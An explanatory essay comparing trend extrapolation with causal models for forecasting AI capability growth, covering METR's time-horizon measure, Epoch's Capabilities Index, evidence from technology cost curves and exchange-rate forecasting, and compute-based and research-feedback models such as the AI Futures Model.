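# When causal models beat simple extrapolation in forecasting AI progress

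## What is forecast, and by which kinds of model

Forecasters of AI progress estimate how capable AI systems will be at a later date. Some extend a straight line through past measurements. Others build causal models, which derive progress from its presumed causes, such as computing power, research labour and AI systems' help with their own development. People in the field disagree about which approach better predicts results that were unknown at the time of the forecast.

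Take a system that completes, about half the time, software tasks that occupy a skilled person for 60 minutes. If that length doubles every seven months, the best system fourteen months later will manage tasks of 240 minutes. A no-change forecast, which repeats the latest value, leaves the figure at 60. With $h_0$ for the length today and $d$ for the doubling time, the first forecast is

$$h(t) = h_0 \cdot 2^{t/d}$$

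and everything in it hangs on $d$ staying put.

Most of the argument about method concerns two series, the 50% time horizon (the measure in this example) and the Epoch Capabilities Index. Both are outputs of statistical models, so a forecaster who extends either one is extrapolating from estimates.

### The 50% time horizon

METR, a research non-profit that tests AI systems, introduced the time horizon in 2025. An AI system's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs to do tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the system runs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do.

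Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software. One of the easiest is to pick the shell script out of four file names, which takes a person three seconds; one of the hardest is to speed up a trading simulation with custom graphics-chip code, which takes eight hours. They timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. Each AI system then tried each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a pass or a failure. Through each system's passes and failures they fitted a logistic curve:

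$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $t$ is the task's length and $p$ is the chance of success. Fitting the curve gives two numbers for each system, $h$ and the steepness $\beta$. When $t$ equals $h$, the bracket is zero and $p$ is one half, so $h$ is the 50% horizon. The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, so the 60-minute system above would have an 80% horizon of 10 to 15 minutes.

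In a second step, Kwa and colleagues estimated the trend by regressing the logarithm of the horizon on release date for systems from GPT-2 in 2019 (2 seconds) to o3 in early 2025 (110 minutes). They got a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. The first step does not use release dates, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, so the method does not force the points onto an exponential.

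The slope is more reliable than any single horizon. If the suite contains tasks that are easy for machines, all systems' horizons rise together and the slope hardly changes. In a forum reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a plausible systematic error in the human timings shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

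METR's time horizon doesn't measure progress evenly. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. They found that it mostly does, but that difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. A system therefore gets from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Horizons also vary by type of task. METR (2026) found them 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer use than on software. The length of the available tasks also limits which horizons can be measured. METR warned in May 2026 that values above 16 hours were unreliable on its suite, and in November it released an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains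 Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score per AI model, which the research organisation Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks, or standard tests. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who started with 1,324 scores of 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. Most models had taken only some of the tests. But if model A and model B share one test, and B and C share another, then A and C are comparable through B, and a statistical fit can use all such chains at once. It rests on one equation:

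$$\text{expected score} = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(C - D)\big)$$

$C$ is the AI model's capability, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha$ is a slope for how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. This is nearly the same curve as METR's, except that METR bases difficulty on how long tasks take people, while here it is estimated from the scores.

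The equation doesn't fix the scale, since adding ten to every $C$ and every $D$ leaves all the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 by convention. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current version, a Bayesian fit that gives each model a range as well as a score (the 2025 paper used least squares). The fit doesn't use release dates or computing power, so the roughly straight rise of the frontier over time is again a finding. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a gain of 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's horizon when the index launched. Ho and colleagues had already found that their capability score predicted the logarithm of the horizon well ($R^2$ of 0.85).

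The equation also shows why raw benchmark scores, which run from 0 to 100%, are hard to extrapolate. Epoch AI gives the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. Suppose the best model's capability is 115 and rises by 15 points a year. Its expected scores in successive years are then 0.2%, 4%, 48%, 96% and 99.8%. Capability grows at a constant rate, but the score rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. A line through the first two years predicts 8% for the third, instead of 48%. A line through the second and third years predicts 92% for the fourth, which is close, but 136% for the fifth.

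The same progress can also raise scores by different amounts on different benchmarks. In Epoch AI's example, WeirdML has the same difficulty as ARC-AGI but a shallower slope of 0.08, so a model's capability must rise about 35 points to move its score from 20% to 80%, compared with 13 points on ARC-AGI. Guessing alone scores 25% on four-option questions, and faulty questions can keep the top score below 100%. The formulas for the time horizon and the ECI have no such floor or ceiling, though both measures still depend on tests hard enough to distinguish the best systems.

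### The ladder of models

Here $y$ is a series on the scale where its trend is roughly straight (the logarithm of the horizon, or the ECI itself), $T$ is today and $s$ is the time ahead. The S-curve and the faster-than-exponential curve apply to the horizon $h$ itself. The forecasting models below run roughly from the simplest to the most elaborate.

| Model | Forecast for time $T+s$ | What the forecaster has to estimate |
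|---|---|---|
| No change | $y_T$ | nothing |
| Random walk with drift | $y_T + \mu s$ | the average step $\mu$ |
| Fitted trend (log-linear for the horizon) | $a + g\,(T+s)$ | level $a$ and slope $g$ |
| S-curve | $L / (1 + e^{-r(T+s-m)})$ | ceiling $L$, rate $r$, midpoint $m$ |
| Faster than exponential | each doubling takes a fixed fraction less time than the one before | level, first doubling time, the fraction |
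| Hidden general ability | $\sigma(\alpha(C-D))$, with $C = a + g\,(T+s)$ | level and slope of $C$; $\alpha$ and $D$ for each benchmark |
| Causal, driven by compute | $C = k \log F + b$ | $k$, and the future paths of $F$ and $b$ |

The best forecast for a random walk without drift is its latest value, because the series moves only by accumulated shocks that average zero. A random walk with drift also moves by a constant average step, so the forecaster adds that step for each month ahead, and the error band widens with each month. Forecasters usually estimate the step as the last value minus the first, divided by the time between them, so the values in between don't affect the estimate.

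A drift forecast and a fitted trend both look like straight lines, but the drift forecast starts from the latest observation and the trend starts from the current value of the fitted line. If the line is at 60 minutes today and the newest system reaches 90, then one doubling later the trend gives 120 minutes and the drift forecast, with the same slope, gives 180. They differ because the newest system's deviation from the line is permanent in the drift forecast but noise in the trend. Such a deviation existed when Kwa and colleagues fitted their long-run line, which o3 was clearly above.

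Curves with more parameters can bend. An S-curve, for example, grows almost exponentially at first and then levels off at a ceiling, but the early part contains hardly any information about where that ceiling is. If the 60-minute system follows an S-curve with a ceiling of 4,800 minutes and the same underlying doubling time of seven months, it reaches 231 minutes after fourteen months, compared with 240 on the pure exponential. That difference is far smaller than the error on any one horizon. METR avoids fitting such curves partly because small differences in the data produce very different ceilings.

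The forecast is just as sensitive to an upward bend in the trend. If the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon after fourteen months is about 260 minutes, again barely distinguishable from the 240 minutes that a constant doubling time gives. But infinitely many such doublings fit into 70 months, so the forecast reaches infinity at that point. For systems released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line in minutes or a hyperbola, which also reaches infinity at a finite date.

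The hidden-ability model forecasts bounded benchmark scores indirectly. Ho and colleagues first estimate how fast the frontier's capability rises, which is 0.55 units a year on their original scale (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), or about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They then extend that line and convert the result into a score using the benchmark's own S-shaped equation, so the forecast flattens as it nears the maximum score. This method assumes that one number can sum up a model's ability. Claude models do better than that number predicts on the coding test SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that it may be wiser to extrapolate the benchmark directly where such differences matter.

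All the models so far need only a calendar. A causal model needs inputs. The simplest one in Ho and colleagues' paper makes capability depend on training compute $F$, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training:

$$C = k \log F + b$$

Here $k$ is the return to more compute and $b$ the quality of the algorithms. Better algorithms do the work of extra compute, which is the idea behind effective compute: training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. If $b_0$ is the quality in the base year, effective compute is

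$$E = F \cdot e^{(b-b_0)/k}, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad C = k \log E + b_0$$

With the central values of $k = 0.168$ and $b$ rising by 0.297 a year, efficiency improves about sixfold each year, so a developer could match last year's model with about a sixth of the compute.

More ambitious causal models explain where $b$ comes from. In these models, research labour improves the algorithms, and once AI systems do some of the research, AI capability contributes to its own growth. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report for which language models did the primary drafting, describes one such model, published by Tom Davidson in 2023. It has parameters for how readily AI can substitute for human researchers, how fast hardware costs fall and how much training efficiency improves. According to the report, whether forecasters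 using the model expect a gradual transition or a burst depends largely on how fast they think automation will proceed.

### Complex is one thing, causal another

The models on the ladder differ in two separate ways: how many parameters they have and whether they represent causes of progress. The fit behind the first version of the ECI had 253 free parameters (a capability for each of 179 models, a difficulty and a slope for each of 38 benchmarks, less two fixed by convention), none of which represents a cause of progress. The compute equation has only two, or three if $b$ grows at a constant rate, but it is causal, so it can be used to predict what happens if developers stop buying more chips. An S-curve can't be used this way, however many parameters it has. Evidence that complicated curves forecast badly is therefore not by itself evidence against causal models.

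Even a causal model that gets the causes right can forecast worse than a trend line. Ho and colleagues estimated $k$ from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, and the three estimates differ. The table applies the compute equation to each estimate, assuming either that compute quadruples every year or that it stops growing. The two right-hand columns are calculated from their estimates.

| Family used to estimate $k$ | $k$ | Yearly rise in $b$ | Yearly gain in $C$, compute quadrupling | Yearly gain in $C$, compute flat |
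|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.40 |

As long as compute keeps quadrupling, the choice of family hardly matters, and all three versions give values close to the 0.55 from a plain line. This agreement is not very impressive, because $b$ is defined as whatever compute leaves unexplained. If compute stalls, the versions range from 0.26 to 0.40. Past data do little to narrow that range, because compute and algorithms improved together and their contributions are hard to separate. Allowing for the statistical uncertainty within each family, Ho and colleagues can only place the yearly efficiency gain between 1 and 50 times.

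A causal forecast also needs the right inputs, because it is conditional: it predicts what happens if compute follows a given path. A forecaster who has the true equation but wrongly expects compute to level off will be off by 0.17 to 0.28 units a year, while straight-line extrapolation will be about right. If compute does level off and the forecaster expected it, the extrapolation is off by 0.15 to 0.29 units a year, and even the worst of the three estimates of $k$ gives a forecast closer to the truth.

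## The case for extrapolating the trend

People who extrapolate AI trends usually argue that AI improves for many reasons at once (more chips, more spending, more data, better algorithms) and that these have grown together for years, so the date can stand in for all of them. Future dates also don't have to be forecast, while a causal model needs a coefficient and a forecast for every cause, and each of those can be wrong.

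AI's own record is too short to settle much, so the best evidence for this view comes from older technologies.

### Fifty-three technologies and an error band

In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), Farmer and Lafond backtested a random walk with drift on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polystyrene and milk. For each past year, they averaged the last five yearly changes in the logarithm of cost, assumed that average change would continue, and compared the resulting forecasts with actual costs. This gave them 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each based only on that technology's past costs.

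Their main result is a formula for how wrong such a forecast should be. A drift forecast goes wrong for two reasons: new shocks accumulate after the forecast date, and the forecaster has the average step slightly wrong to begin with. For a forecast $\tau$ steps ahead,

$$\text{error} = \tau(\mu - \hat\mu) + \sum_{i=1}^{\tau} n_i$$

where $\mu$ is the true average step, $\hat\mu$ is the forecaster's estimate, and the $n_i$ are shocks with standard deviation $K$. The variances of $\tau$ independent shocks add up to $K^2\tau$. An average of $m$ past changes has variance $K^2/m$, and since the forecast multiplies that mistake by $\tau$, it contributes $K^2\tau^2/m$. Together:

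$$\text{variance of the error} = K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

Suppose a capability measure has quarterly shocks with a standard deviation of $K = 0.5$ doublings, and a forecaster estimates the drift from eight quarterly changes. Four quarters ahead, the variance of the forecast error is $0.25 \times (4 + 16/8) = 1.5$. The standard deviation is about 1.2 doublings, or a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For the 60-minute system with a seven-month doubling time, the forecast after a year is 197 minutes, with a one-standard-deviation range of 84 to 460 minutes. A no-change forecast of 60 minutes is only 1.4 standard deviations below that forecast.

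Half a doubling a quarter is a large shock, but fast-improving technologies have shocks of that size. DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in the data, had yearly shocks equivalent to about 0.6 doublings a quarter. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster are generally noisier, with $K$ roughly proportional to the rate of improvement.

The true band is wider than this. The forecaster has to estimate $K$ from the same eight changes, which multiplies the expected squared error by $(m-1)/(m-3)$, here 1.4, and raises the factor from 2.3 to 2.7. In the technology data, squared errors grew with $\tau$ as the formula predicts but were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to correlation between successive shocks, so that an unusually good year tends to be followed by another. Once they allowed for this correlation, the formula matched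 the errors well over all 20 years, although they had chosen the strength of the correlation to fit those same errors. With correlation that strong and the correction for $K$, the factor in the example is about 3.6.

The formula also shows that a longer record reduces forecast error. Its second term exceeds the first once a forecast reaches further ahead than the record reaches back. Farmer and Lafond's errors fell steadily as they lengthened the record from 4 changes to 16, as expected if the average step is stable. A forecaster who fits only the last year of AI systems therefore loses accuracy, unless the slope has changed. Forecasts more than 11 years ahead showed signs of bias, with progress slower than forecast, but few of the series were long enough to test this.

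Farmer and Lafond offer the drift forecast as a benchmark that more detailed methods should beat. They expect methods that use data on production, patents and research spending to improve on it.

### A causal input that added little

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) backtested six formulas for predicting cost on 62 technologies, including Wright's law and a generalised form of Moore's law. Wright's law, from a 1936 study of aircraft, holds that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The usual explanation is that production causes the fall, because manufacturers learn by making things. Under the generalised Moore's law, cost simply falls exponentially with time.

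| Formula | What cost depends on | Accuracy out of sample |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | cumulative production | best overall |
| Wright, lagged | cumulative production a year earlier | similar to Wright |
| Moore | time | close to Wright, slightly worse far ahead |
| Goddard | annual production | worse at short range |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | cumulative and annual production | worse far ahead |
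| Nordhaus | cumulative production and time | large, erratic errors |

The Nordhaus formula combines the two best predictors and fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so poor that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final ranking. They blamed overfitting. The choice among the other five formulas mattered little, since errors varied about ten times more between technologies than between formulas.

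Time and production tie because production itself usually grows exponentially. If the logarithm of cumulative production rises by $r$ a year, and the logarithm of cost changes by $\omega$ for each unit of that rise, then cost changes by

$$\mu = \omega r$$

a year. With $r$ constant, so is $\mu$, and Wright's law becomes a straight line in time. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, give the figures for solar modules: $\omega = -0.380$ and $r = 0.318$, whose product is $-0.121$. The average yearly change in the logarithm of cost, measured directly, is also $-0.121$.

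Lafond and colleagues backtested trend extrapolation and a production-based model on 51 technologies. They gave the production model the true later values of production, which no live forecaster could have, and its forecasts were still only slightly better. The two methods mostly erred in the same direction and by similar amounts.

Their error formula explains why. If Wright's law is correct, the variance of its forecast error is

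$$\sigma^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\cdot\frac{r_f^2}{\sigma_x^2 + r_p^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the size of the shocks to cost, $r_p$ and $r_f$ are the average growth of cumulative production before and after the forecast date, and $\sigma_x$ is how much that growth varied in the past. If growth never varies, the fraction equals one and the formula is the same as for the drift forecast. A forecaster can measure the effect of production well only if production has sometimes grown fast and sometimes slowly. For solar modules the fraction is 0.85, assuming growth continues at its past average. With five past changes and a forecast five years ahead, knowing production reduces the variance by only 7%, provided the shocks are the same size. Cumulative production is especially unhelpful in this respect because adding up the years smooths out their ups and downs.

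Some studies find that one predictor does better than the other. Lafond and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Stephan Alberth in which production predicted costs far better than time did, though he measured how far ahead the forecasts reached in doublings of production. They also cite a study by Christopher Magee and others in which costs kept falling exponentially in fields where patenting, used as the measure of experience, did not grow exponentially, which would favour time over experience.

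This is good evidence for extrapolating while the inputs keep growing at their usual rate. We can learn almost nothing from it about what happens when they don't. Nagy and colleagues note that their database has too few cases in which production departed from exponential growth. If production suddenly sped up, Wright's law would predict faster cost reductions, while Moore's law would predict no change in their pace. AI forecasters have the same problem with compute, as the three LLaMA-based estimates showed. Lafond and colleagues therefore recommend forecasting from time under business as usual, and from production when a decision would change production, if production causally affects cost.

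### Models that lost with the right inputs

Economists found a stronger version of this result much earlier. In 1983, Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff tested models that predicted exchange rates from money supplies, interest rates and other economic causes. They gave the models the true future values of these inputs, as Lafond and colleagues later did with production, but the models were still less accurate than a forecast of no change.

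Later work has mostly upheld this. *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency* (2019) tested three exchange rates over a period that doesn't overlap with the original study's, and could not reject the latest value as a forecast of the average outcome. In *Machine Learning and the Random Walk Puzzle* (2026), four machine-learning methods failed to beat a random walk in forecasting the exchange rate between the Canadian and US dollars. *A New Perspective of the Meese-Rogoff Puzzle* (2025) follows a 2013 survey by Barbara Rossi in treating the random walk without drift as the toughest benchmark. But according to the review *Forecasting* (2020), economic models do less badly over long periods, and some evidence favours methods based on purchasing power parity, the idea that exchange rates move towards levels that equalise prices between countries.

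Much of this may not carry over to AI. *Forecasting skill of a crowd-prediction platform* (2023) gives the standard explanation that anyone who could predict an exchange rate could profit from it, so today's rate should already reflect what traders know, leaving little predictable drift. Trading doesn't remove the predictable part of AI progress in this way. A no-change forecast, which is hard to beat for currencies, would have missed every doubling of the time horizon. The narrower lesson for AI is that a model with correct inputs can still fail if its estimate of their effects is wrong or doesn't hold in the next period.

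### Simple against complex methods

Green and Armstrong (2015) make the broadest claim for simplicity in *Simple versus complex forecasting*. They collected 32 papers with 97 comparisons between simple and complex methods, on subjects from product sales to election results. In 81 of the comparisons, the simple method was more accurate or about as accurate. Across the 25 papers with usable figures, complex methods had errors 27% larger on average. For causal models alone, simple versions did at least as well in 19 of 23 comparisons, and complex versions had errors 25% larger on average. In one of these studies, a simple smoothing of past air traffic had errors about 11% smaller than those of ten elaborate econometric models that used more information.

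Green and Armstrong are advocates of simple methods, though. They wrote the review as the introduction to a journal issue on simplicity, Armstrong had argued against complex econometrics since the 1970s, and they decided which methods counted as simple. Their interpretation of one reviewed paper drew objections from its authors. Green and Armstrong did repeatedly ask for contrary evidence, publish their ratings, and call their own assessments crude. I would not put much weight on the exact 27% figure.

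The review's definition of simplicity matters more for AI forecasting. It counts a method as simple if the people who use the forecast can understand it, however many variables it has. One of its successful examples is an election model with 27 equally weighted causal variables, whose errors were 48% smaller than those of the typical regression model. So the review supports both trend lines and causal models that users can understand, and it isn't evidence that extrapolating a trend over time works better than modeling its causes.

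### Why METR extended its line

In METR's best-known forecast, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated the time-horizon trend to tasks that take a person one month, or 167 working hours. They chose a month partly because new employees often start to be useful around then, so a system at that level might pick up the context of a job as a person does. They also couldn't rule out that such a system would be capable of catastrophic actions.

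Errors in the measured horizons would not move the forecast date much. If every horizon were wrong by a factor of ten, the line would shift by 3.3 doublings, which is less than two years at 207 days per doubling. As a check on the slope, a separate trend was fitted to only the systems from 2023 to 2025, without the shortest tasks, and it agreed with the trend going back to 2019.

Kwa and colleagues' central estimate for when AI could do one-month tasks was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. If progress followed the faster trend of 2024 and 2025, there would be a 50% chance of reaching that point by the end of 2027, but that trend was based on only seven frontier systems. They warned that the interval leaves out most of their uncertainty, which comes from whether the trend will change and whether the test tasks resemble real work. They thought that training for longer independent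 work and automating AI research would probably speed up the trend, and that limits on compute could slow it down.

The interval would be too narrow even without those two problems. Farmer and Lafond's formula, with shocks of half a doubling per quarter and six years of past data, gives an 80% interval about four years wide for the same date. The shock size is an assumption, but a straight line fitted to past horizons doesn't account for accumulating shocks of any size.

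### How long should a trend last?

Farmer and Lafond's formula treats the average step as fixed. The blogger Scott Alexander considers the possibility that it changes in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a post on Astral Codex Ten. He is responding to people who answer every AI trend by saying that exponential growth must eventually level off. He agrees that it must, but points out that forecasters have repeatedly predicted the levelling-off too early, for birth rates, solar power and, in an S-curve forecast from early 2026, METR's time horizons.

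He says the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand the process behind it. Without that understanding, he recommends Lindy's law, the assumption that a trend will last about as much longer as it has lasted already. He dates the current era of AI from 2019, which gives another seven years and a 22% chance that the trend ends in less than two.

Those numbers follow from one assumption, that the observer has come across the trend at a random point in its life. A trend that has lasted $a$ years then lasts at least $s$ more with probability

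$$P = \frac{a}{a+s}$$

For $a = 7$ and $s = 2$ this is 7/9, so the chance of an earlier end is 22%. The seven further years are a median because the distribution's mean is infinite.

The rule that a trend will last as long again as it already has is less informative than it looks. Applied every year to a trend that lasts 20 years, it predicts too early an end for the first ten years and too late an end for the last ten. These errors balance over the trend's whole life, but a forecaster wants to know which half the trend is in. Aviation is an example of the second error. Speed records rose for decades, through several generations of engine, and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h, when the rule would have predicted the longest continuation.

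The estimate also depends on the trend's start date. Alexander says that a trend's age should be counted from its last change in shape. Kwa and colleagues saw signs of faster progress from 2024. If that was a real change, the trend was only about two years old in 2026, and the chance of another change within two years rises from 22% to 50%. The rule also doesn't predict the direction of the next change, which could be a further acceleration.

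Farmer and Lafond's forecasts improved with longer records, but this doesn't show that older trends are safer to extrapolate. If a trend's average step is constant, a longer record improves forecasts simply by giving a better estimate of that step. If trends were equally likely to break in any year, a trend's age wouldn't help a forecaster predict whether it will continue. I think Alexander's argument succeeds against anyone who claims, without a model, that AI progress is about to stop, but it gives much weaker support to a forecast that progress will continue for seven more years.

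### Two objections to the evidence from technology

Technologies with long cost records may be the ones whose trends lasted. Lafond and colleagues concede that their data probably have a strong sample bias, since most of the series come from published examples of experience curves. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 that showed no significant improvement, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. They judged improvement over each complete series, which is a form of look-ahead because a forecaster partway through the series could not have known which technologies to leave out. Repeating the test on random halves of the 53 remaining technologies, as they did to check robustness, can't detect this problem.

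I doubt that it overturns the result. A technology that has never improved gets a roughly flat drift forecast, which may well be right. Technologies that improve for a long time and then stop are the damaging cases. The construction costs of coal power plants, for example, fell until about 1980 and then rose. Some of the series that Farmer and Lafond kept also contain breaks, and the measured errors include them. With more failures in the data, the error band would probably be wider, especially far ahead, where progress already tended to fall short of the forecasts.

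Measures of performance often follow the same pattern as unit costs, which weakens the other objection, that unit costs aren't capabilities. Farmer and Lafond used costs because the data existed and could be compared across technologies. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017) reports work by Christopher Benson and Magee, who found improvement of 3% to 65% a year in 28 technological fields. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) also treats exponential improvement in performance as widespread, and takes it as an empirical fact that the level of effort in a field is unimportant for its rate of progress. If that were true of AI, research spending would be a useless input to a causal model, but the paper assumes the claim in its own model and doesn't test it on AI.

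Time horizons fit this pattern less well. A doubling every 207 days is growth of about 240% a year, far above the fastest of those 28 fields. The comparison is loose, because a cost in dollars per watt has a natural unit, while a time horizon depends on which tasks METR chose and how long people took to do them. Nguyen and Fithian found that task difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so the trend line would bend as AI systems passed through that range even if they improved at a steady rate.

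## The case for modelling the causes

People who build causal models of AI progress think the trend has been steady because its inputs grew steadily, and they expect that steady growth to end. Chip production, investment, electricity and recruitment could all limit growth within a few years, while AI systems could take over part of the research. A forecaster who only extrapolates the trend over time can't account for either change.

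The reasoning fits in one equation. Suppose the time horizon $h$ depends on effective compute, the product of training compute $F$ and algorithmic efficiency $A$. Then

$$\frac{d\log h}{dt} = \gamma\left(\frac{d\log F}{dt} + \frac{d\log A}{dt}\right)$$

where $\gamma$ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. While $\gamma$ and both growth rates in the bracket stay constant, $\log h$ is a straight line in time, as the logarithm of cost was for solar modules. When one of the growth rates changes, the slope changes too, and past horizons alone don't show by how much.

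### Compute as the only input

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a forecast on this equation with compute as the only input. For the growth of algorithms they used an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the production of ideas:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\theta} X^{\lambda}$$

Here $X$ is the compute that developers spend on experiments, $\lambda$ is the return to more experiments, and $\theta$ is how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. Dividing by $A$ shows that algorithms grow at a rate proportional to $X^\lambda / A^\theta$. If $X$ grows steadily, that ratio settles at a constant, which requires $A$ to grow at $\lambda/\theta$ times the rate of $X$. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that developers split compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions,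 so both grow at the same rate $g$. Putting this into the first equation gives

$$\frac{d\log h}{dt} = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\theta}\right) g$$

If compute growth halves, so does the growth of the horizon.

In the earlier example, the system's horizon starts at 60 minutes and doubles every 7 months. If compute growth halves after 14 months, when the horizon has reached 240 minutes, each later doubling takes 14 months. The horizon then reaches 16 hours after 42 months instead of 28, and one working month after 89 instead of 52. The more distant milestone is delayed more because more of its doublings fall in the slow period.

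Whitfill and colleagues ran the same calculation with OpenAI's own spending projections, under which compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and then slows. Under those projections, a one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 if the historical trend continued. At 80% reliability the delay is seven years, because the 80% horizon is shorter today and has more doublings left when the slowdown begins.

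Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which contains systems of different sizes with the same algorithms. One slope fitted all 30 data points well ($R^2$ of 0.91, or 0.95 after a correction for inefficient training), though the points levelled off somewhat at the largest sizes. If the levelling off is real, the delays would be longer, with a one-week horizon coming seven years late instead of two. They don't consider this evidence decisive.

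The test also covers only $\gamma$, the effect of training compute when algorithms stay the same. It doesn't show that compute drives algorithmic progress, which the forecast of a delay depends on. From 2018 to 2025, compute and horizons both grew at steady rates, but OpenAI's staff also grew by about 1.6 times a year, so the history fits other explanations. Adding human researchers to the equation makes little difference to the forecast for a moderate slowdown. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that halving compute growth would then cut horizon growth by 45% instead of 50%.

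Compute is the bottleneck in the model, which rules out a software-only singularity, where AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without extra compute. AI researchers would make more difference if compute were not the bottleneck.

### The loop in the AI Futures Model

Research feedback is central to the AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, released in December 2025 and described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Thomas Kwa, the METR researcher who led the original time-horizon paper, summarised its equations in a comment below the post. One turn of the loop goes like this:

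1. The modellers supply future paths for the leading developer's compute and human staff. Fixed shares of the compute go to training, to experiments and to running AI coders.
2. Human and AI coders divide up the coding tasks. One task can hardly replace another, so the tasks that AI can't yet do hold up the rest. Extra coders also get in each other's way: by default, four times as much coding labour does only twice as much work.
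3. Coding labour and experiment compute together determine how many experiments the developer can run. More of one only partly makes up for a shortage of the other.
4. The number of experiments, multiplied by research taste, gives research effort. Research taste is skill in choosing and interpreting experiments, and AI systems replace the researchers whose taste is worse than theirs.
5. Research effort improves the algorithms according to Jones's equation, with research effort in the place of $X^\lambda$.
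6. Better algorithms and more training compute raise effective compute.
7. The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-curve in the logarithm of effective compute. As that share rises, coding labour in step 2 grows, and the loop starts again.

METR's time horizon sets the scale of the S-curve in step 7, though it isn't part of the loop. The modellers plot horizons against effective compute instead of the date and extend the trend to the length at which they think AI could replace a project's whole coding staff. They call such an AI an Automated Coder. The effective compute at that point marks 100% automation, and an estimate of how much AI helps coders today sets the rest of the curve. After that point, the pace of progress depends mainly on how quickly AI's research taste improves and how much compute is available for experiments.

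So the model still extrapolates a trend. The post lists the method under benchmark trend extrapolation and says that such forecasts probably have "a better historical track record than intuitions alone". This compares trend extrapolation with intuition, not with causal models, so it supports using METR's data but isn't evidence that the loop makes the forecasts more accurate.

### Measured and guessed parameters

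The AI Futures Project says that data support only some of the model's parameter values and that the rest are intuitive guesses. The most influential values are a mixture of the two. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, two of the modellers, each chose their own values.

| Parameter | Where the value comes from | What it affects most |
|---|---|---|
| Current doubling time of the horizon | METR's data, adjusted by judgement (Lifland uses 5.5 months) | date of the Automated Coder |
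| Whether later doublings get easier or harder | judgement | date of the Automated Coder |
| Horizon that an Automated Coder needs | judgement (about 125 years for Lifland, less for Kokotajlo) | date of the Automated Coder |
| How fast AI's research taste improves | past speed at which AI moved through the human range on other measures | time from Automated Coder to superintelligence |
| Speed of research with unlimited coding labour | judgement, with a 90% range from 2 to 201 | time from Automated Coder to superintelligence |

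A simplified calculation in calendar time, without research feedback, shows how much the forecast depends on the guesses. Going from a time horizon of 60 minutes to one of 125 working years takes about 18 doublings, or 10.5 years at seven months each. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, it takes 5 years. Lowering the requirement to 3 working years gives 7.3 years with constant doubling times and 4.3 with shrinking ones. Yet over the first fourteen months, forecasters can't use METR's measurements to distinguish constant doubling times from shrinking ones.

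Kwa's METR research note *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that, in the full model, changing only the parameter for whether doublings get easier or harder can move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kokotajlo found a smaller effect with his own settings. Switching to constant doublings moved the date from 2029 to 2034, or to 2030 at the faster recent pace of about four months per doubling.

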